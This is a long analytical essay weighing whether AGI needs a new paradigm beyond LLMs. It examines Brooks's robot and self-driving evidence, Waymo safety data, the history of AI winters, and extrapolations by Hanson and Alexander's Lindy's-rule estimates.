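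The 2026 results refute several claims that sceptics made in support of the insufficiency claim. Systems built around LLMs have produced original proofs, at least one construction that an expert had never seen, and arguments millions of lines long. These results are hard to reconcile with Bender's description of LLMs as parrots. Whether the results also refute the insufficiency claim itself depends on what counts as refining current methods.

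The evidence supports the sceptics' narrower claim that bigger pretraining runs alone would not be enough. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, and the difference in their capabilities came from a new kind of training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* found that progress on a capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. The jump came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's had a similar one about a year later, which nostalgebraist suspects was the same change arriving late. That pattern looks more like a new idea spreading than like companies buying more chips.

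Pachocki gives much more of the credit to training a model to predict a huge amount of data, and thinks the other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from it. Both views can be true, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that a model already produces occasionally, and a poor predictor would produce little for it to strengthen.

Marcus has a stronger claim to vindication in the use of tools. In a 2025 post, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that a model that writes and runs code is already the hybrid of networks and symbols he had recommended. Lean is an even better example by that standard, because it is pure symbolic logic that programmers wrote by hand. The obvious reply is that mathematicians use computers too, and nobody thinks their brains lack anything for that reason. Lean can also reject a bad step,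 but it did not suggest the length of the chain of theta lifts or the strange code in the unique games proof. On the available accounts, the network produced the ideas and Lean made sure they were correct, which supports Marcus about reliability more than about invention.

These results bear on one of LeCun's objections to LLMs, but not on his main one. In 2024 he complained to Lex Fridman that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. Reasoning models got round this by writing more tokens for harder questions, though this is cruder than the search through abstract representations that LeCun wanted. His main objection, which he repeated in Paris in July 2026, is that text leaves out most of the physical world. Text can fully capture a proof, because a proof is made entirely of symbols, so an LLM could prove even very hard theorems without knowing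 what will happen to a cup at the edge of a table.

Critics find these replies too convenient. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, and that they will reconsider only when it does something else. The charge fits anyone who once said that solving a Millennium problem would change their mind, but it fits Marcus less well. Marcus forecast on launch day that Astra would struggle with open-ended tasks, and its score on the freelance projects bears this out. Marcus also has less room to change the test, because the bet with Brundage sets out its tasks in writing and has a deadline of the end of 2027. Two of the ten tasks, on long programs and checkable proofs, now look well within reach. However, the wording requires a system to do them reliably for any program or any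 published proof, and nobody has yet shown that a system can do either.

None of this is a paradigm change in Kuhn's sense. As far as outsiders can tell, the systems are still large networks that learn by small adjustments to their weights, and the people who build them still ask the same kinds of question. In the industry's looser sense, reasoning models were a new paradigm, and they came from the same companies that the sceptics thought were taking the wrong approach. There may have been other new paradigms of this kind since. Claude failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August and helped to prove it in November, and Anthropic has not explained how much of the difference came from a better model, from new ideas published in between by other people and systems, or from Alpöge.

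## The evidence from robots and self-driving cars

Rodney Brooks bases his case for a long delay on machines that have to interact with the physical world, unlike the systems that produced the proofs and programs of 2026. He has worked in AI since 1976, co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later started a company whose robots work in warehouses and factories.

### Driving as a lower bound on AGI

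In May 2019 Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* roughly as follows:

1. An AGI could do whatever a person can do, including drive a car.
2. A machine might learn to drive without having human-level intelligence. Driving is therefore a lower bound, and AGI can't arrive before machines drive as well as people.
3. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran a self-driving start-up, expected driverless cars to join the roads gradually "over the next 30 to 50 years."
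4. AGI is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away, and probably much further, because driving is a small part of what people can do.

Urmson's range was 2049 to 2069. Brooks's own date for AGI was much later. In 2018 he told an interviewer 2200, and in the 2019 post he wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the date he was already using in his talks. He gave no calculation for the extra century. The driving argument doesn't provide one either, because a lower bound of 2069 is as consistent with AGI in 2070 as with AGI in 2300.

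Step 3 may also rest on a misreading. A reader of the post replied with longer quotations, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. That sounds like a forecast of how long it takes to replace a country's cars rather than to develop one that can drive itself. Brooks answered that the early services would be Level 4, meaning cars that need no driver but work only in certain places or weather. He took Urmson's 30 to 50 years to refer to Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions. The quoted passages don't mention Level 5, so the reader's interpretation seems more natural.

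Using Urmson's forecast as evidence against early AGI is also circular. If AGI arrived in 2035, it could presumably learn to drive soon afterwards, and the forecast would be wrong. Anyone who accepts a forecast of 2049 or later for driving has therefore already assumed that AGI won't come sooner, which someone who expects AGI by 2035 has no reason to grant.

### Aeroplanes and rockets

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares the field to the history of flight. He likens early AI to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects current AI to have effects on that scale. But in his analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon, which requires rockets that work on different principles, not better aeroplanes.

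He adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is. If the Earth were much bigger, chemical rockets might never have been enough. The standard rocket equation gives an idea of how much this matters. Ignoring air resistance,

$$\frac{\text{mass at launch}}{\text{mass that reaches orbit}} = e^{\,v/c}$$

where *v* is the speed needed for orbit and *c* is the speed of the exhaust. For the Earth *v* is about 7.9 km a second, and a good hydrogen rocket has a *c* of about 4.4, so the ratio is 6. On a planet of the same density but twice the diameter, *v* doubles and the ratio is 36. At four times the diameter, it is about 1,300. Brooks thinks AI researchers are in the position of someone two hundred years ago who knew neither number.

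Brooks's analogy is a good description of what needing a new paradigm would be like, but it isn't evidence that AI needs one. He says he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. Engineers know that an aeroplane cannot reach the Moon because its wings need air. Nobody has identified a comparable limit for neural networks, and whether one exists is the question in dispute. The history of flight also gives little support to the idea that a new paradigm would take centuries, since people landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

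### Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, which he has promised to score every year until 2050. Most are predictions that something will not happen before a given year.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Brooks's date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo operates in 15 US cities |
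| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Close in San Francisco, with remote human help |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration not before 2026, affordable product not before 2035 | No demonstration by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
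| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks says LLMs were it |

Brooks's record against the industry is very good. In 2019, when Elon Musk was promising a million self-driving Teslas within a year or so, Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that were circulating among executives in 2017. Eighteen had come due, and all of them had failed.

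The form of Brooks's predictions helps him, though. "Not before 2028" is wrong only if the event happens earlier, so a delay of any length counts as a success. Brooks acknowledges that many of his dates now look too optimistic, but that kind of error doesn't lower his score.

Brooks also judges his own predictions. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he predicted but, in his view, are not what people had promised. The main example is his taxi prediction for 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He doesn't count it as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars stop in fewer places than a human driver would. Waymo advertises its rides as "fully autonomous" in *From the road* (2026). Brooks has a point about what the companies promised,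 but his original wording did not mention remote help, and a forecaster who had predicted 2024 would surely have claimed a success.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, his mid-2026 update, Brooks relaxes the rule for his prediction about 50 cities by agreeing to count services like Waymo's. He declares the prediction correct 18 months early. It probably is, since Waymo would have to add 35 cities by the end of 2027 to prove it wrong. But he expected the company to reach ten cities in 2026, and it had reached 15 by October.

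Brooks's prediction about the "next big thing" matters most for the insufficiency claim. He counts LLMs as the successor to deep learning that he expected by 2027. In the same January post, however, he explains that LLMs run on deep networks whose basic units date from around 1960. He also predicts that researchers will try many replacements for those methods but that no clear winner will emerge by 2036. He can't easily claim both that the successor arrived on time and that the field still lacks one. If LLMs are a form of deep learning, the successor hasn't arrived, and his prediction has one year left to come true.

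### Driverless taxis in late 2026

In his 2019 post, Brooks said that every self-driving vehicle on public roads anywhere had a safety person on board. By October 2026 Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It gave 15 million rides in 2025. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the state regulator's data and finds 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, which was 50% more than a year earlier. But Waymo stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents and did not return to them until the end of July.

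It is harder to tell how much of this the cars do by themselves. Brooks describes three groups of people who help them: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who give a car in difficulty instructions such as "turn left instead", and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. In January he wrote that remote interventions were believed to happen every few miles. The regulator's data suggest that they are much rarer. Waymo reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance from July to September, which is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The figure counts stops, so it may miss help given to a moving car.

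Self-driving cars can depend on human help even if they rarely need it. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. So many requests came at once that the staff could not keep up, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. That autumn, a delivery lorry was unloading a nine-foot pallet outside Brooks's house on a steep, narrow street. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time he made it back off by walking towards it. He thinks any human driver would have worked out what the lorry was doing and turned round.

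The safety record is nevertheless good. The best independent evidence is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo has to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often don't, so the study used incident descriptions to select only those crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas and years, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million driverless miles.

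ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. The study's data end in 2024, when the cars were not yet using freeways. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). The two groups were therefore not driving in quite the same conditions.

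Waymo's own figures are larger and more favorable. The company says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as a percentage. One reason for caution is that the cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles in California last summer, so crashes during those miles could not have injured anyone inside them.

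Engineers achieved all this with deep learning, laser sensors, detailed maps and some human help. They did not need a new paradigm to get from no driverless cars to 51,000 rides a day in one state. Brooks can correctly reply that Level 5 still doesn't exist.

### Robots in ordinary homes

Home robots are far behind. Brooks's standard is a robot that can handle the steps, clutter and narrow gaps in just about any house, and in mid-2026 he knew of no laboratory demonstration of one. Some robot vacuum cleaners navigate very well but cannot climb a single step. Films of humanoid robots dancing or turning somersaults, which Brooks calls "humanoid robot theater", prove little because the robots have practised those exact moves on hard, clear floors. He says that when humanoid companies show visitors a robot handling objects, a person is controlling it remotely.

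Independent tests in unfamiliar homes are hard to find, so most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell robots or from sceptics. Brooks is both a sceptic and a seller, since his company sells robots on wheels. In one of the more serious company tests, in April 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence put wheeled robots with two arms into homes that were not in their training data and told them to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The robots put dishes in sinks and straightened bedding, though they did not always succeed, and they couldn't have climbed stairs. That October the journalist Joanna Stern tried Neo, a humanoid that the company 1X was starting to sell for the home. An employee in a headset was operating it, and it took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher.

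These tests are more than a year old, and robots have probably improved since. But robots have no record comparable to that of driverless taxis, for which a regulator counts trips and outside researchers count crashes.

### Moravec's paradox, teenagers and cats

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that computers could do well at intelligence tests and draughts but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve perception and movement, so animals do both very well and without effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and in his view people find it hard mainly because they are bad at it.

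The contrast has since become starker. AI has now settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, while Brooks can still point out that four-year-olds open doors with handles they have never seen before. Apart from driving and lifting heavy parcels, a nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job.

Still, the paradox has exceptions. Vision is evolutionarily ancient, yet neural networks matched people at classifying photographs by about 2015, a decade before they could do research mathematics. Driving is another exception, since it also depends heavily on vision and movement. Moravec himself expected faster computers to close the gap by the middle of this century.

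LeCun makes a similar point but draws a different conclusion. In Paris in July 2026, he said his company's world models were meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does, Dina reports. He has long used two comparisons to explain what AI is missing. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, whereas car companies have needed years and enormous amounts of recorded driving to train self-driving cars. A house cat, which has no language, understands its surroundings well enough to plan a jump onto a crowded shelf.

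The comparison with teenagers is about how much practice a learner needs, but it overstates how well teenagers drive, because 20 hours of practice produces a beginner. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, while Waymo's cars crash less often than the average adult. The cars did learn very inefficiently, since 271 million miles is about 20,000 years of driving for a typical American. But a company has to accumulate that experience only once and can then copy the result into every car.

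The cat is a better example for LeCun, because no robot, however expensive, can yet do what a cat does. But it is weaker as an argument about AGI. A cat's skills don't enable it to do intellectual work such as accounting, and AI has overtaken people at many kinds of intellectual work without first becoming as capable as a cat, so being good at one evidently doesn't depend on being good at the other.

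### Why robots lag behind

Brooks and LeCun both think researchers are missing a principle. LeCun proposes a model that predicts the consequences of actions. Brooks thinks developers train robots as if they were characters in a video game, ignoring weight, force and momentum, which account for most of the difficulty in helping a frail person out of a bath. He is confident that developers are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. He has also argued that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, but admits that this argument "may not hold up".

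A shortage of data would explain much of the same evidence without any missing principle. The web holds trillions of words, but no comparable store of hand movements exists, let alone one that records what the fingers felt. V-JEPA 2, which controlled a robot arm, had 62 hours of robot recordings to learn from. Brooks's complaint about the wrong data partly supports this explanation. If video leaves out touch, engineers could put pressure sensors on gloves and robot hands and train ordinary networks on the readings, which would be expensive and slow but would not require a new paradigm.

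Hardware also limits robots. Brooks says that humanoids run for minutes on a battery and that robot hands with fingers have improved very little, while simple suction grippers have become much better. Remote control offers a rough way to separate hardware problems from AI problems. A human operator supplies all the intelligence a robot could need, so any remaining failures come from the machine or the link to it. Even under remote control, Neo took about five minutes to do a job that a person does in seconds, a gap that better AI alone would not have closed.

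The last explanation, reliability, best accounts for the history of self-driving. At a conference in 1987, Brooks heard the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announce that a car had driven itself along an autobahn at 90 km an hour. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020. Part of the delay was the wait for deep learning, but Brooks told a reader in 2019 that by then edge cases were holding up deployment. These are rare situations that good average performance hides.

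The IIHS figures show how demanding this is. Human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one every 246,000 miles. A car that drove 99.999% of its miles without a crash would have one every 100,000 miles, about two and a half times as often as a human driver. A mathematical AI can fail 9,999 times and succeed on the next attempt because the proof checker discards the failures, but a car can't discard a collision, and a robot can't discard a mistake it makes while lifting an elderly man out of bed.

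These explanations are compatible, and nobody has worked out how much each contributes. Companies can use money and time to reduce the problems caused by scarce data, poor robot hands and the many rare situations. Only a missing principle would support the insufficiency claim, and driving, the one physical skill that companies have pursued on a huge scale, has not needed a new principle so far.

### Whether AGI has to wait for robots

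Brooks's first step assumes that AGI must be able to do physical things. If AGI is defined by intellectual work alone, driving doesn't set a lower bound on when it could arrive. People don't usually think general intelligence depends on driving either, since a blind mathematician is no less intelligent for being unable to drive. If AGI must include physical skill, the bound is valid, but it depends on when a machine could drive as well as a person, not on when such machines are everywhere.

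Those dates can be far apart for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to Sacramento and San Diego only in August 2026. Insurers want reliable claims data before they price automated miles differently from human ones, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. The service also has to make money, and the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. A city may lack driverless taxis because the operator has no permit or too little funding, so Brooks's count of cities measures regulation and finance as well as the technology.

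Driving is also a much weaker reason to expect a long delay than it was in 2019, since machines can now do most of the task, in some places more safely than people. Home robots are a harder test for anyone who thinks an AGI should be able to nurse a patient or mend a pipe. But even so, Brooks's earliest date for an affordable robot that can get around an ordinary house is 2035, 265 years before his date for AGI.

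## How long a new paradigm might take, judged from history

Brooks never explained how he arrived at a date as late as 2300, but others have tried to calculate one from the history of AI. If the insufficiency claim is true and AGI needs a new paradigm, how long that takes depends on how quickly researchers find ideas of that size, and the past is nearly the only evidence of how quickly they do.

### Early promises and AI winters

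AI got its name from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. The workshop took place in 1956, which is usually given as the year the field began. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true, and the theorem prediction took 38 or 68, depending on whether a 1996 computer proof in algebra counts as important.

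The promises soon became more general. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation.

Governments paid for much of this research. In 1966 a committee told the US government that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI programs worked on small examples but not on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. Both governments cut funding, and the years from about 1974 to 1980 became known as the first AI winter. Interest revived in the 1980s with expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules from specialists in a field such as medicine. These systems were expensive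 to maintain and failed on unusual cases. The market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and a second winter lasted into the 1990s.

In 1983, Hanson, then a 25-year-old physics student, read about new AI demonstrations, concluded that human-level AI must be near, and left for Silicon Valley, where he did AI research for nine years. In Blaze Media's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he admits he was wrong and says that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950.

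This history is a good reason to distrust claims that AGI is close when they are based on an impressive system, but it can't be used to estimate how far away AGI is. By 1900, every prediction that powered flight was imminent had failed, yet the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake lately, with most expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did, according to Todd (2026), who scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that expecting what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. However, these forecasts were mostly about how far known methods would go, and it is harder to predict when someone will have a new idea.

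### Why neural networks took so long

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned from examples. Neural networks didn't become the leading approach to AI until after 2012. Only some of the reasons for this 54-year delay would apply to the next paradigm.

The perceptron's main limitation was mathematical. With two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, a single-layer perceptron outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than some threshold θ, and otherwise outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold. Suppose it has to output 1 when exactly one input is on. It would need

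$$w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta, \qquad 0 \le \theta$$

The first two conditions imply that *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than θ, which contradicts the third condition. So no amount of training can teach a single-layer perceptron this rule. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this and many deeper limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

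A network with an extra layer can follow the rule easily, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. The missing technique was backpropagation, which efficiently calculates how a change to each weight would affect the error. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the underlying mathematics in 1970. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how useful it was for neural networks, and by 1989 LeCun was using it to read handwritten digits.

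Most of the field still preferred other methods for another two decades. In 2012 the network that Sutskever helped build won the ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up. It had trained for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Most of its techniques were more than 20 years old, but neither the cards nor a collection of over a million labelled photographs existed in 1989.

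Roughly speaking, the first half of the delay was a wait for a training method and the second half was a wait for chips and data. Companies now have enormous computers and most of the world's text, so if a new paradigm can use them, only the first half might happen again. But the second half also had another cause. For two decades neural networks did no better than their rivals on most problems, so few people worked on them. If the successor to LLMs already exists, it may look just as unpromising.

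### Hanson's extrapolation

Hanson's estimate of centuries goes back to 2012, when he went to a conference on the use of probability in AI, a subject he had worked on 20 years earlier. The best demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true, which impressed him because he knew how hard the problem was.

Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that his part of the field had come 5 to 10% of the way from where it stood 20 years earlier to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. Several colleagues with 20 years' experience roughly agreed. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same speed, the time remaining is

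$$\frac{20}{f} - 20 \text{ years}$$

That is 180 years at 10% and 380 years at 5%. Hanson originally wrote that "at current rates of progress" there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe a great many. The narrower range of "two to four centuries" appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), where he also said he thought copying a human brain in software might be faster, taking about a century.

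Hanson kept asking the same question at conferences and private events until 2017 and got about 15 answers. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, lists them by subfield in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, and Claire Cardie estimated 20% for language processing. Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping at under 1%, which implies a wait of about two thousand years or more. Two people said constraint satisfaction, the kind of problem involved in making a timetable, had passed human level 20 years earlier.

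Hanson asked people to judge their subfield as researchers had defined it 20 years before, because they might otherwise define it in hindsight around whatever had done well. This precaution makes sense, but it can also exclude new approaches that later turn out to matter most.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compared his answers with a 2016 survey that put a similar question to machine-learning researchers, and extrapolated both in the same way. ("HLAI" means human-level AI.)

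| People who answered | Number | Median years to human level, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's contacts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |

A single answer of 5% in 2012 would give the figure of 372 years, which is 400 years in all minus the 20 already past and the eight from 2012 to 2020. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with 20 years' experience. Restricting the survey to such people lengthens the estimate, but only to 142 years, and leaves just eight respondents.

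Newcomers may have given shorter estimates because progress had recently sped up. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said their subfield was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who gave Hanson an opinion. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance in one decade and 8% in the next. A veteran of both decades will report 10% in 20 years, and at that rate the field needs another 180 years. If its progress keeps quadrupling every decade, it needs less than 20. Hanson's estimate therefore depends heavily on his assumption that the rate stays constant.

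Some of the answers also look wrong in light of later progress. At Cardie's rate of 1% a year, language processing would have covered only another 13% of the distance to human level between 2013 and 2026, and would get there in about 2093. LLMs have probably made much more progress than that on almost any measure. The estimate for grasping looks more accurate, because robots still handle unfamiliar objects poorly, though Dollar had already noticed progress speeding up in 2014.

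There is also no known way to measure "distance to human level", so a researcher who says 5% is guessing how much work remains on unsolved problems. Hanson told Blaze Media that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". He meant this as a warning to optimists, but it applies equally to the experts he surveyed.

His later estimates are somewhat shorter. In 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He also thought AI progress was unlikely to be "lumpy". He expected it to come from many modest advances rather than a few huge ones, which would mean AGI does not depend on one great idea. In his undated answer to Blaze Media, from around the time of GPT-3, his median had come down to about 2150, with wide uncertainty. He was pretty sure AGI would not arrive within 30 years and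 was happy to bet on it.

By then Hanson's main evidence was economic. He said that AI's share of world income had long been very low and was rising very slowly. Todd counts $100 billion in combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. That is still less than a thousandth of the world economy, so Hanson is right that the share is low, but he can no longer say that it is rising slowly.

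### Lindy's rule

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reached much shorter estimates from the same history. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he used Lindy's rule, which holds that, as a rough guess, something will last as long again as it already has. Transformers arrived in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so he guessed that an idea of similar importance would take another nine years. He guessed 16 years for an idea as big as deep learning, which he dated to 2010.

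The rule has a simple mathematical basis. Consider the whole gap between one breakthrough and the next, and suppose that today is equally likely to fall anywhere within it. If *T* years have already passed, the remaining wait is longer than *t* years only when those *T* years are less than a fraction *T*/(*T* + *t*) of the whole gap. Therefore

$$P(\text{wait longer than } t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

With *T* = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance that the breakthrough comes within three years is 25%. Alexander gives this figure, and for deep learning he gives the same chance within about five years. He points out that this is roughly how long people who believe in LLMs expect AGI to take.

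The formula also gives a 10% chance that the next idea as big as the transformer will take more than 81 years, since 9/(9 + 81) is a tenth. Very long waits are likely enough under the formula that the average wait is infinite. Someone who accepts the rule should therefore worry about the next few years and also take a delay of a century seriously.

| Starting point | *T* in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 10% chance of more than | Chance of more than a century |
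|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years | 2% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years | 8% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years | 14% |
| The field of AI, 1956 | 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 630 years | 41% |

Counting from 1956 gives a 26% chance of waiting more than 200 years. The results differ this much because they depend on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. Counting from 1956 treats the past 70 years as one unbroken wait, which makes sense for someone like Deutsch, who thinks AI researchers have yet to find the idea that matters. Nine years is more natural for LeCun, who objects to LLMs but not to deep learning. The rule converts an opinion about how much is missing into a date, so it can't be used to choose between these views.

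Alexander's choice of landmarks also affects the result. He lists neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. The gap from 1967 to 2010 is 43 years, and the next three are seven, five and two. The shrinking gaps could mean that progress is speeding up, or that recent inventions look more important now than they will in 50 years. Including the 1986 backpropagation paper would have split the long gap into two of about 20 years each.

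He regards his dates as an upper bound, because AI now has far more researchers than it used to and may soon have AI systems working on it too. One way to allow for this is to count research effort instead of years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that effort has been doubling every five years and continues to. Under the rule, there is an even chance of a breakthrough by the time the total work done since the starting point has doubled. That takes about four years if the count starts in 2017 and five if it starts in 1956, since most of the work done since 1956 is recent. On this assumption, the starting point hardly matters, and a wait of centuries is very unlikely.

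But this version assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Alexander similarly expects growth in the number of researchers to roughly cancel out the increasing difficulty of the problems, which is a reason to count in years after all. The number of human researchers also can't double every five years for very long.

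AGI may also need more than one new idea. The redesign Dupoux and colleagues propose, for example, has three main parts. Suppose AGI takes two ideas as big as the transformer, that work on the second can't start until someone has found the first, and that each wait has the odds in the table. The chance of having both within three years is about 4%, compared with 25% for one. The median wait rises from nine years to 28, and the chance of waiting more than a century rises from 8% to 18%. If people can look for both ideas at the same time, the median is about 22 years. Needing several breakthroughs makes AGI within a few years much less likely, but doesn't by itself make centuries the best guess.

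### From obscure papers to AGI in seven years

After someone discovers a new paradigm, it still has to be developed into a working AGI. In late 2025, two people who both doubted that LLMs would become AGI argued about this on an internet forum. One put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, and thought that even if somebody soon discovered the right paradigm, it was extremely unlikely to go from a first paper to a working AGI within seven years.

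The other replied that in 2018 LLMs were the subject of a paper or two, and the best AI systems could not pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs, which were solving previously unseen problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This would have sounded absurd in 2018. The next paradigm might develop even faster, because researchers now have far more computing power, much better software and many experts in running programs across thousands of chips.

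In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander similarly argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which companies have now done. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any large lab willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a network the size of a human brain.

The sceptic replied that LLMs improved very quickly in those seven years but did not become AGI, so their history doesn't show that seven years is enough. The estimate also depends on the example, since it took about 40 years to get from the mathematics of backpropagation to the ImageNet network. The sceptic added that some of today's software would be useless for an idea outside deep learning, and that unusual ideas are hard to fund. The sceptic also pointed out that LeCun published a definite plan in 2022 and said in 2024 that carrying it out would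 take at least a decade and probably much more.

They were partly measuring different things. The optimist agreed that an idea can remain obscure for far longer than seven years. But many little-known research programmes have been running for decades, and one of them may already have most of what it needs. The period that matters for preparation is from an idea's first impressive results to AGI, and that could be short even if the idea is old. Neural networks, for example, took more than half a century to win the ImageNet competition, but only another ten years to produce ChatGPT.

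When pressed to justify such low odds, the sceptic cited an intuition about the pace of AI and borrowed an argument from Deutsch: nobody can assign probabilities to new science, because predicting the content of a future discovery would require making the discovery yourself. If that is right, it undermines the sceptic's own figure of less than 0.1%, because someone who can't predict when a discovery will happen has no grounds for ruling out the next seven years. The optimist said that odds of less than 20% would have been fine.

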